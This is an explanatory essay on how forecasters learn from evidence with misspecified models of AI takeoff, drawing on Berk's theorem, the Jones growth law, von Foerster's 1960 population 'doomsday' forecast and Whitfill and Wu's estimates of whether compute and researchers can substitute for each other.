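# Learning from a Wrong Model of AI Takeoff

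## Learning from evidence inside a fixed model

An AI takeoff is a so far hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and the pace of AI progress changes as a result. Forecasters look at much the same evidence: benchmark scores, the computing power needed for a given level of performance, and company reports on how much code AI writes. But they interpret it with different growth models. In some models, every advance makes the next one harder to find, so progress fades unless somebody keeps adding researchers. In others, better AI systems do more of the research, so each improvement helps produce the next. Both effects exist, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, find in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the evidence on their relative strength is preliminary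 and sometimes mixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about runaway software progress rest on weak data and misspecified models.

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Statisticians, and later economists, have worked out what happens when people use such a model to learn from evidence.

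Suppose two forecasters, Dana and Axel, see the same data every month and correctly update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Dana is sure that AI research meets diminishing returns, but unsure how steep they are. Axel is sure that AI research speeds itself up, but unsure how fast. However much data they see, they will not in general reach the truth or even agree with each other. Each moves towards the answer that best fits the data among those their own assumptions allow, and grows more certain of it.

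### Updating over a set of values

A model is a set of possible descriptions of how the data arise, each identified by the values of one or more parameters. Dana's model might contain every growth curve with a returns parameter between 0.2 and 0.9, and Axel's every curve with that parameter between 1.1 and 2.

Bayesian updating operates on the weights that a learner gives to these values. Each value θ starts with some weight, called the prior. When an observation arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each value by the probability which that value had given to the observation, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again. With independent observations Y₁ to Yₜ, this comes to:

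weight of θ after t observations ∝ prior weight of θ × q_θ(Y₁) × … × q_θ(Yₜ)

Here q_θ(Y) is the probability of Y according to θ. The update shifts weight from values of θ that predicted badly to values that predicted well. Because it only multiplies weights, a value that starts with weight zero stays at zero. Dana starts with zero weight on every value above 0.9, so those values stay at zero whatever Dana observes.

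She may not notice any problem. A theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that her beliefs will converge with probability one under her own model and prior. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that this guarantee no longer holds when the true source of the data lies outside the model.

To say where her beliefs do go, one needs a measure of how badly each value fits. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

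D(θ) = E[ log( q(Y) / q_θ(Y) ) ]

Here q is the true probability, the logarithm is natural, and E is the average over data from the true source. D(θ) measures how much better the truth predicts the data than θ does, on average per observation. It is zero when θ agrees with the truth and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the truth and θ changes its value. A learner who thinks a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.9 loses an average of 0.51 per toss, while one who thinks a coin is fair when it lands heads with probability 0.9 loses 0.37. The θ with the smallest D(θ) is the best-fitting value, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value.

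### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the usual assumption that the truth is somewhere in the model and asked where belief ends up. Under certain conditions, he showed, it ends up confined to a limited set of values, and these are the best-fitting ones. Esponda and Pouzo, who are economists, give the theorem in a form that includes the speed. Take any closed set C of values that leaves out the best-fitting ones, and let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest divergence anywhere in the model. Then

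weight on C after t observations ≤ L · e^(−t(ρ − something that shrinks to zero))

for some constant L. The weight on everything except the best fit dies away exponentially. Nothing in the statement requires the best fit to be true, or even good.

To see why, we can divide the likelihood of every value by the likelihood of the true source, which doesn't change how the values compare because the divisor is the same for all of them. The weight of each value θ is then its prior weight times e^(−S), where S is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios log( q(Yᵢ) / q_θ(Yᵢ) ) over the observations. By the law of large numbers, the average of these ratios converges to D(θ), so after t observations the weight of θ behaves like e^(−t·D(θ)). The ratio between the weights of two values therefore behaves like e raised to minus t times the difference between their divergences.

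Dana's updates depend on how much better some values predict than others, so any misfit that all her values share cancels out. If her best value predicts terribly and the rest predict slightly worse, she becomes as certain, and as quickly, as someone whose best value is exactly right and whose other values predict worse by the same margin. Growing confidence within a model is therefore no evidence that the model is right. To test the model, she would have to look at something else, such as how often events occur that are nearly impossible under her best value.

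When the model holds a continuum of values, the proof needs the averages to converge at all values together. To ensure this, Esponda and Pouzo assume that the range of values is closed and bounded, that the probabilities vary continuously across it and never differ too wildly from the true ones, and that the prior puts some weight everywhere in it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that a finite list of parameters can't describe. The learner need not be Bayesian either, since the econometrician Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, converges to the same best-fitting value.

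### A fair coin and four wrong descriptions

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a coin. Let it be fair, and let the learner's model allow only four values for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For a fair coin the divergence works out as

D(θ) = 0.5 · log(0.5/θ) + 0.5 · log(0.5/(1−θ))

Suppose the learner starts with equal weights and sees 100 tosses, of which 50 are heads.

| Chance of heads | Divergence from a fair coin | Weight relative to 0.6 after the 100 tosses |
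|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ |

After 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads, the learner is almost certain that the coin favours heads. Chance can delay this, because the number of heads will often differ from 50 by enough to narrow or widen the lead of 0.6 over 0.3 considerably. But the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the learner's belief eventually settles on 0.6.

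Now suppose the model contains only two values, 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally far from the truth and have equal divergences. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference follows a random walk. After 10,000 tosses it is typically about 100 in either direction, and in roughly 96 runs out of 100 the learner favours one value, determined by chance, at odds of more than 700 to 1. If the tosses go on forever, the difference keeps returning to zero and changing sign, and the learner keeps switching from near-certainty in one value to near-certainty in the other. Berk found in his 1966 paper that belief need not converge when several values tie, and *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020), an online note on statistics, uses the name "Berk's paradox" for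 the near-certainty that a tie produces.

The learner in this case began with the right forecast, because equal weights on 0.25 and 0.75 give heads a probability of exactly one half. Updating then made the forecast worse. Someone who holds two crude scenarios for AI progress, a fizzle and an explosion, and shifts between them with each new result may be in a similar position. The strength of their conviction at any moment can be mostly noise, and an equally weighted average of the two scenarios may predict better than either one.

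### When the observations form a trend

Coin tosses suit Berk's theorem because each toss is independent of the others and the coin never changes. Measurements of AI progress are not independent, since this year's systems build on last year's, and the process that generates them changes as companies add money, chips and, lately, AI systems that do AI research. There is also only one history of AI progress, with a modest number of data points.

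Dependence is the easier problem. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a version of Berk's theorem for data with complicated dependencies when every description in the model is wrong. Instead of relying on the law of large numbers, he assumes that each description's log-likelihood per unit of time converges to a fixed number. A description's weight then decays exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its long-run divergence rate and the lowest one in the model. He also assumes that the prior does not favour descriptions whose log-likelihood per unit of time takes very long to settle.

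His worked example is a random stream of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The learner considers only descriptions in which the next digit depends on some fixed number of previous digits. None of these is true, because keeping track of whether a block is even takes unlimited memory, but descriptions with longer memories come closer. The learner therefore never settles on one description and keeps shifting its belief towards longer ones. Its forecasts of the next digit still converge to the true probabilities, yet it always treats the sequence 0, 1, 0 as possible, when that sequence can never occur. So a good record of short-range forecasts does not show that the forecaster is right about the mechanism. Dana could forecast every quarter correctly and still be wrong about whether a takeoff can happen.

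Shalizi also proves that when all the descriptions are wrong, a forecast that averages over them, rather than relying on one, does at least as well as they do on average by the usual measures of error. Its advantage grows with how much the descriptions disagree.

His theorem does not solve the harder case, in which the source of the data changes. He doubts that Bayesian updating can succeed at all where "the past performance of the likelihood is not a guide to future results". This is a real concern in AI research. Two descriptions can give the same predictions for every year in which humans do the research and completely different predictions for the years after AI systems take over the research. Until then, the data are equally likely under both descriptions, so updating does not change their relative weights from those in the prior.

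### The growth law that the forecasters dispute

Most formal work on the question starts from one equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate in an economy, and forecasters now apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, roughly the amount of useful work that a given quantity of computing hardware yields, and E is research effort. Ord (2026) explains the two exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. In Jones's version it is at most 1, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output if they duplicate work. β accounts for the easier ideas being found first, and the larger it is, the harder each further improvement becomes. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research.

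As long as humans do the research, E grows for reasons outside the equation, such as hiring. Dividing both sides by A gives a software growth rate of E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E, so software grows r times as fast as effort. This holds for any positive r, so a steady exponential trend from the human era can match what both Dana and Axel expected. They will disagree about r only if they disagree about how fast effort grew. Published estimates of r depend on that measurement and fall on both sides of 1.

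Full automation changes the picture. The research workforce then consists of AI systems running on a given stock of hardware, and better software means proportionally more of them, so E = kA. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, make this substitution in the version of the law that Chan and colleagues use:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now c · A^(λ−β), and how growth behaves depends on the sign of λ − β. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as A rises. Software keeps improving, but roughly as a power of time instead of exponentially. If r equals 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula becomes infinite at a finite time, 1/((λ−β)·c·A₀^(λ−β)) after the start, where A₀ is the starting level.

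The difference is easier to see in the successive doubling times, each of which is 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In this table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

| β | r | First four doublings, in months | Time for all four | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 6.0, 7.9, 10.4, 13.8 | 38 months | keeps slowing |
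| 1.0 | 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 24 months | same pace |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 6.0, 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 | 17 months | infinite at 25 months |

Nobody in the debate seems to expect the infinity. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where the model breaks down, and that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Ord likewise thinks that proponents claim only that a hyperbola fits some substantial part of the path better than an equally simple curve would. (Ord also writes r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 on both definitions but the numbers differ: the last row of the table has r = 1.67 in the usual notation and 1.4 in his.)

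Dana's model is this law with r below 1, and Axel's is the same law with r above 1. If automated research had r = 1, and the data were plentiful and well-behaved, Dana's estimate would settle near 0.9, the top of her range, and Axel's near 1.1, the bottom of his. They would agree closely about next year but remain certain of opposite outcomes over the next decade.

The power law may also be wrong for every value of λ and β. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A · log A. Here log A grows exponentially, so A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. No choice of exponents in the power law reproduces this path. Suppose Axel fits the power law to the most recent stretch of such data. The current growth rate is log A, and matching the way it rises with A gives him λ − β = 1/log A. The time to infinity is one divided by the product of the growth rate and λ − β. That product is 1,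 so he forecasts infinity exactly one unit of time ahead, where a unit is the time in which log A grows about 2.7-fold. A year later he fits new data and again gets one unit. Each fit may look excellent, but his best-fitting value of r drifts down towards 1, and his forecast date moves back as fast as time passes.

Even an observer who uses the right law needs time to detect acceleration. Li and colleagues model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random moments, and compare a constant arrival rate with one that rises by a fixed factor after each idea. An observer who wants an error rate of 5% in both directions needs about (32.5/ℓ²)^(1/3) ideas, where ℓ is the logarithm of that factor. With λ − β = 0.4, as in the last row of the table, and ideas so large that each one doubles A, this comes to seven or eight ideas. The eighth doubling would arrive on average after 22 of the 25 months.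 If each idea raised A by only 5%, the observer would need about 44 ideas but only about three doublings, because many small arrivals give more information about the rate than a few large ones.

Real observers would do worse than these figures, because the test assumes that the observer knows the initial rate at which ideas arrive and sees each idea as soon as it arrives. Outsiders instead see model releases, papers and, as Li and colleagues note, incomplete records of which results hold up.

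### Data that do not depend on the learner, and data that do

So far Dana and Axel have only observed. The learner's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, and if neither Dana nor Axel influences AI companies, their beliefs don't affect the data in their charts either. Such data are called exogenous. Berk's and Shalizi's theorems are about exogenous data, for which the best-fitting value depends only on the model and the world. Two people with the same model therefore end up at the same value, whatever they do in the meantime.

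The director of an AI laboratory, by contrast, influences the data she learns from. If she believes that returns to research diminish steeply, she may cut the research budget, and she will then estimate the returns partly from the slower progress that follows. Data that depend on the learner's own actions are called endogenous, and economists rather than statisticians have done most of the work on them. Esponda and Pouzo's framework changes the mathematics above only by replacing the divergence D(θ) with D(θ, a), where a is the action. The learner's belief converges to the value of θ that fits best on average over the actions she takes, so a different pattern of actions can produce a different best fit.

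In one of their examples, a worker's output is, apart from noise, (ability + effort) × return. He overrates his ability and tries to learn the return from his results. Suppose his true ability is 1, he believes it is 2, and the true return is 1. If he puts in an effort of 1, his output averages 2, and the return that best fits his belief is 2/3. If he puts in an effort of 8, his output averages 9 and the best fit is 0.9. In both cases the results fit his model perfectly, so he has no reason to doubt his belief about his ability. A low estimate of the return also gives him a reason to put in little effort, which keeps the estimate low. Esponda and Pouzo use the term Berk–Nash equilibrium for a situation where the action is the best one given the belief, and the belief is the best fit to the data that action produces.

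## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026

World population is the best-known series that once looked hyperbolic and then stopped looking so. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population at dates between the time of Christ and 1958. They concluded that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, wrote the paper with two of his students.

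Like Dana and Axel, anyone who followed the population figures after 1960 was learning from exogenous data. We now have sixty-six years of data since the forecast, so we can check how long the wrong model looked right and which evidence made it look right.

### The formula

Biologists usually let the growth rate of a population fall as its numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space. The population then levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that humans might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and its growth rate might rise with its size:

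growth rate of N = a₀ · N^(1/k)

N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants. This is the growth law for fully automated AI research again, with people in place of software quality and 1/k in place of λ − β. Because 1/k is positive, N becomes infinite at a finite date t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The best fit had t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. The typical gap between the curve and the data was 7%. Because k is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀, and the growth rate is about one divided by the time left. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

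To support its date, the paper points out that the same formula, applied to the population evidence of their own times, would have let Charlemagne predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about ten years. But the time left was shrinking too, and the margin was about a quarter of it for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon and in 1960. Li and colleagues prove, for their random version of the AI growth law, that the relative uncertainty about the time left does not vanish as the singularity approaches, even for an observer who knows every parameter. So errors in years shrink under any hyperbola as the date approaches, and this is not evidence that the hyperbola is the right model.

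Von Foerster and colleagues also noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. This is true in calendar time, but under their formula the population doubled about five times over the two thousand years of data and would double infinitely many times in the next 67 years.

### Right about the level, wrong about the growth

The next table compares the formula with the UN's current estimates. The last two columns give the average growth per year since the row above.

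| Year | Formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The growth rate of world population peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to UN data reported in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). Growth therefore stopped accelerating less than three years after the 1960 paper appeared. Yet the formula was only 6% below the true population in 1990, and only 12% above it even in 2000. Errors of that size were not alarming for a curve that had missed its original data by 7%.

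One reason for the delay is that a population's size is the accumulated result of all its past growth. From 1975 to 1990, the population predicted by the formula grew about half a percentage point a year faster than the real one, which added up to a gap of only 7% over the fifteen years.

The other reason is that the population first got ahead of the formula, growing faster than it required in the 1960s and early 1970s. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), which fits its own hyperbola with a singularity in 2037, dates the departure from the curve to about 1950 and finds that it began with a small boost towards the singularity. Demographers usually describe the change from large families to small ones as a fall in death rates followed a generation or so later by a fall in birth rates, which would produce a temporary boost like this before growth slowed.

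### What someone who kept refitting would have believed

If Axel had followed the world's population instead of AI, sure that its growth was hyperbolic but willing to revise when it would become infinite, the date he forecast would have depended on which data he fitted.

Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If N is a hyperbola with exponent 1, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The tangent to the plot at any time t reaches zero 1/g years later, where g is the growth rate at t. A hyperbola with exponent 1 that matches this growth rate therefore has its singularity at t + 1/g.

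The second column of the next table gives the date of infinite population that makes von Foerster's curve pass through the actual population, with his K and k unchanged. The last column gives t + 1/g. The growth rates for 2000 and 2026 come from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which both use UN data.

| Year | Singularity that matches the level | Growth rate | Singularity that matches the growth rate |
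|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2021 | just over 2% | about 2012 |
| 2000 | 2030 | about 1.2% | about 2083 |
| 2026 | 2048 | 0.83% | about 2146 |

If Axel had fitted the level, his forecast date would have changed little for decades. In 1990 it would have been 2025, less than two years from the original. By 2000 it would have moved to 2030, still within the error that the 1960 paper allowed.

If he fitted the growth rate, the date would have moved about two years later for every year that passed, because population growth has been closer to a straight line. The world added somewhat under 70 million people in 1963 and, according to DataReportal, 69 million in the year to October 2025, although the number was higher in between. When the yearly addition is constant, 1/g rises by one each year, so the date, t + 1/g, moves two years later.

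Axel can keep using this procedure as long as the population grows, because 1/g is then finite and some hyperbola matches the latest figure. Statistics Times reports a projected growth rate of 0.5% for 2046, which would put his doomsday in 2246. He would run out of dates only when growth stopped, which the UN (2024) expects in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion people.

The date can vary this much because most of the data barely constrain it. Moving the singularity from 2026 to 2100 lengthens the time left by 4% for an observation from the first century, and a slightly higher exponent offsets much of the effect on later observations. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online note with an interactive version of the model, finds that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Yakovenko reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000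 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 that the fits could not settle the date.

Growth rates are much more informative than population totals. A hyperbola's growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), so Johansen and Sornette's three curves imply growth of 2.9%, 2.5% and 2.3% in 2000. The true rate was little more than half the lowest of these. Every hyperbola has a growth rate that keeps rising, whatever its date and exponent, so the steady fall after 1963 was evidence against all of them. Each new population total was evidence against only some of the dates.

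Observers had some excuse for not seeing this by 1975. Past population totals are too rough to give useful growth rates. Two estimates fifty years apart, each with an error of 7%, leave the annual growth rate uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, which is roughly the entire rate the formula gives for 1500. Only modern figures could test the growth rate, and there were few of those. According to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, hyperbolic growth had also resumed after each earlier interruption, so a decade of falling growth could have been one more interruption. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes the divergence as evident since the late 1970s.

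### Critics and defenders

The first critics objected to the prediction of an infinite population. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. In 1962 they published a longer reply whose title distinguished projections from forecasts. The subtitle of the 1960 paper had already made the date conditional on the population growing as it had in the last two millennia.

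The critics were right that a population cannot be infinite, but that did not show whether the formula would be right about 1975 or 1990. A curve that must fail before 2026 can still be accurate until shortly before it fails. The critics needed evidence about when growth would slow, and the impossibility of an infinite population showed only that it had to slow before 2026.

Later checks compared the size of the population with the formula's forecast, and the formula did well. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article in which the mathematician James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby's own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By today's UN estimates, the population was ahead of the forecast by about 13% in 1975 and 8% in 1987. But by 1987 the growth rate had been below its peak for 24 years, so being ahead of schedule no longer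 meant that the growth rate was rising. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. According to SciTechDaily, the formula even did better than most professional forecasts for a while. That is a good reason to respect the model, though it is weak evidence for its mechanism.

A late example is *Hominid evolution* (2010) by the physicist Brandon Carter, who had found the hyperbola before he learned of von Foerster's paper. He wrote that no significant deviation from the formula had "yet become clearly observable", although the original version by then gave a population more than 50% too high. His graph of the data stopped at 2000, and he was interested in orders of magnitude. He did argue that the hyperbolic phase had to end, because the population could hardly grow much faster than human generations allow.

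In Yakovenko's data, which run to 2023, the plot of 1/N bends away from the straight line after 2000. He keeps the hyperbola for 1700 to 2000, which gives a singularity in 2030. He then replaces the singularity, which the data had refuted, with a peak of 8.23 billion people in the same year. The UN figure that DataReportal gives for October 2025 is already 8.25 billion. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but his peak still looks too early and too low.

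Accounts still differ on how seriously von Foerster meant the forecast. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, an essay by the historian MacEachern that draws on von Foerster's papers, describes him as a trained magician who never broke character. Von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke. Rocha, who discussed the forecast paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant to show how hopeless a model with fixed behaviour was, and to press people to limit population growth. The 1960 paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half of its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily.

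On Rocha's reading, von Foerster had no wrong belief to correct, but many of his readers did. SciTechDaily reports that textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography regularly cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually taking it at face value. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says the mistake was to treat a passing demographic change as a timeless law.

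### Two later hyperbolic models

The 1960 paper offered cooperation as a mechanism but explained little about how it worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite one, in which technology determines how many people the land can feed and the population grows to that limit. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use every invention. Doubling the population therefore doubles the rate at which technology improves, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

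Kremer tested his mechanism by comparing populations that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If the mechanism was right, the larger populations should have progressed faster, and by about 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa together were ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, with Tasmania last. This is evidence about the cause of the growth, which fitting a hyperbola to world totals cannot provide on its own. Kremer, who had the advantage of writing thirty years after the growth rate peaked, also assumed that people have fewer children once they become rich. His model can therefore produce a long period of hyperbolic growth followed by a slowdown, so the decline in the growth rate after the 1960s does not refute it.

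In 2020, David Roodman of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy fitted a hyperbolic growth model to world economic output since 10,000 BCE. Output is a better candidate for such growth than population, because income can keep growing when families shrink. He added randomness, so the model gives a distribution of paths instead of one curve. The median path became infinite in 2047. Roodman treated the infinity as a sign that the model left something out, not as a literal forecast.

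Recent decades were also a problem for Roodman's model, because output grew more slowly than its median prediction when, according to the model, growth should have been accelerating. Von Foerster's formula can be refitted with a new date after such a surprise. In Roodman's model, a few slow decades can also be put down to bad luck, because the model includes random shocks. This is more honest than a single curve with a narrow error, but it also means that only a long run of slow growth would be strong evidence against the model. Twelve thousand years of earlier figures, many of them rough guesses, pull the estimate toward acceleration.

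### From population to AI research

In *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, Alexander (2019) describes a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The slowdown of the 1960s broke this loop. Alexander adds that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers, and Li and colleagues likewise present self-accelerating software as a return to the hyperbolic growth of the 1960 forecast.

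The population loop failed at the link from technology to people, because richer parents chose to have fewer children. In automated AI research, the corresponding link is from better software to more AI researchers, which doesn't depend on parents' choices. That loop may fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. But neither the fall in birth rates after 1963 nor the centuries of hyperbolic growth before it is evidence about whether the AI loop will fail, so the value of r for AI software has to come from data about AI software.

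The population case is more useful as a lesson in how to monitor a forecast. Belief in the hyperbola did not keep population growth high, so the data could refute it, and the growth rates did so within about two decades. People who compared totals and let the predicted date move kept believing in it for longer. An observer of AI progress can avoid the first mistake by checking whether growth rates are still rising when the level of a capability index is on trend. They can avoid the second by deciding beforehand how far a predicted date may slip before they question the model itself. Had Axel held himself in 1960 to the published margin of five and a half years, his predicted date would have slipped past it well before 1990 using the growth rate, but only after 2000 using the level.

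## Opposite estimates of the returns to AI research from the same records

Unlike people who followed world population after 1960, people who estimate the returns to AI research don't agree on what to count. Laboratories have hired researchers and bought computing power at the same time, and both have contributed to better software. To forecast what happens when AI systems replace the researchers while the computers stay the same, a forecaster has to separate the two contributions. Different ways of separating them give opposite forecasts from the same records.

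The forecast depends on the returns to research, r, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

### Two equations for 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Eleven of the observations are from DeepMind.

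In the growth law for AI software, they replace research effort with a combination of research compute K, the computing power that a company uses for experiments, and cognitive labour L:

F(K, L) = [ γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is large, a company can make up for missing compute with more people. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches one with fixed proportions, in which extra people add nothing unless compute grows too. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ).

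Nobody can observe F, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what the companies bought. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted to do. If w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of compute and H is the headcount, the cheapest mix satisfies the raw-compute equation:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

σ measures how much a company shifts towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to people. H stands in for L because the paper assumes that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

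The alternative starts from a worry about scale. An experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about how a method will work on the company's largest one, so researchers at a company with bigger models may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore also count experiments instead of units of compute. If T is the compute that a company spends on training, it can afford x·K/T near-frontier experiments, where x is the saving that researchers make by extrapolating from smaller runs. When this number takes the place of K in F, the cheapest mix satisfies the frontier-experiments equation:

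ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

Both regressions allow each company its own constant. The raw-compute equation gives σ = 2.58, so when the price of labour doubles relative to that of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. The frontier-experiments equation gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people can't replace experiments at all.

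### Why training compute reverses the answer

A hypothetical example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory's wages and headcount stay the same while the price of compute falls to a quarter of what it was. The compute it uses for research and for its largest training run both grow a hundredfold.

In the raw-compute equation, labour has become four times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold. That gives σ = ln 100 / ln 4 = 3.3, as if the laboratory had readily replaced people with cheaper compute. In the frontier-experiments equation, one experiment now takes a hundred times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs 25 times as much as before. The laboratory still runs as many experiments per researcher despite the higher cost, so σ = 0.

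In the real data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and wages' share of research spending fell. Whitfill and Wu point out that this makes people and compute look like substitutes if compute is measured in calculations, but like complements if it is measured in frontier experiments, whose price rose faster than wages.

The regressions explain 85.7% of the variation (R²) in the logarithm of compute per employee in the raw-compute version and 98.2% in the frontier-experiments version. The higher R² is not evidence for the frontier-experiments equation, since adding a variable to a regression cannot lower its R². The added variable is also part of the outcome being explained, because of how the paper measures research compute.

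Whitfill and Wu needed research compute for every company and year, but they had only one figure. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year, so research compute K is always a third of training compute T. The left side of the frontier-experiments equation is therefore ln T − ln H − ln 3, where H is headcount, and ln T is also on the right side. That leaves only headcount to explain. Because training compute varied so much more than headcount, R² would be close to 1 even if the price of labour had no effect.

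The assumption also changes what σ measures. With K fixed at T/3, the number of frontier experiments is the same in every company and year, apart from the constant x. The estimate of σ then depends on how much a company's headcount falls, at a given level of training compute, when labour becomes more expensive relative to compute. In the records, it did not fall. But the headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include operations and product staff, so a company that hired a sales team after a successful launch would lower the estimate without any change in how it does research. Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables and say that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of K to T changed over time.

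They give one reason to prefer that estimate. If the raw-compute equation were right, adding training compute to it should not change σ, but σ changed greatly. This argument would be strong if the companies had reported their research compute separately. But an error in a training figure affects both sides of the equation by the same amount, so training compute will seem to matter even if it doesn't. Since training compute and the relative price of labour rose together, this error alone would push the estimate of σ down.

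The paper's other checks change the data or the method:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23 observations) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for hidden common causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

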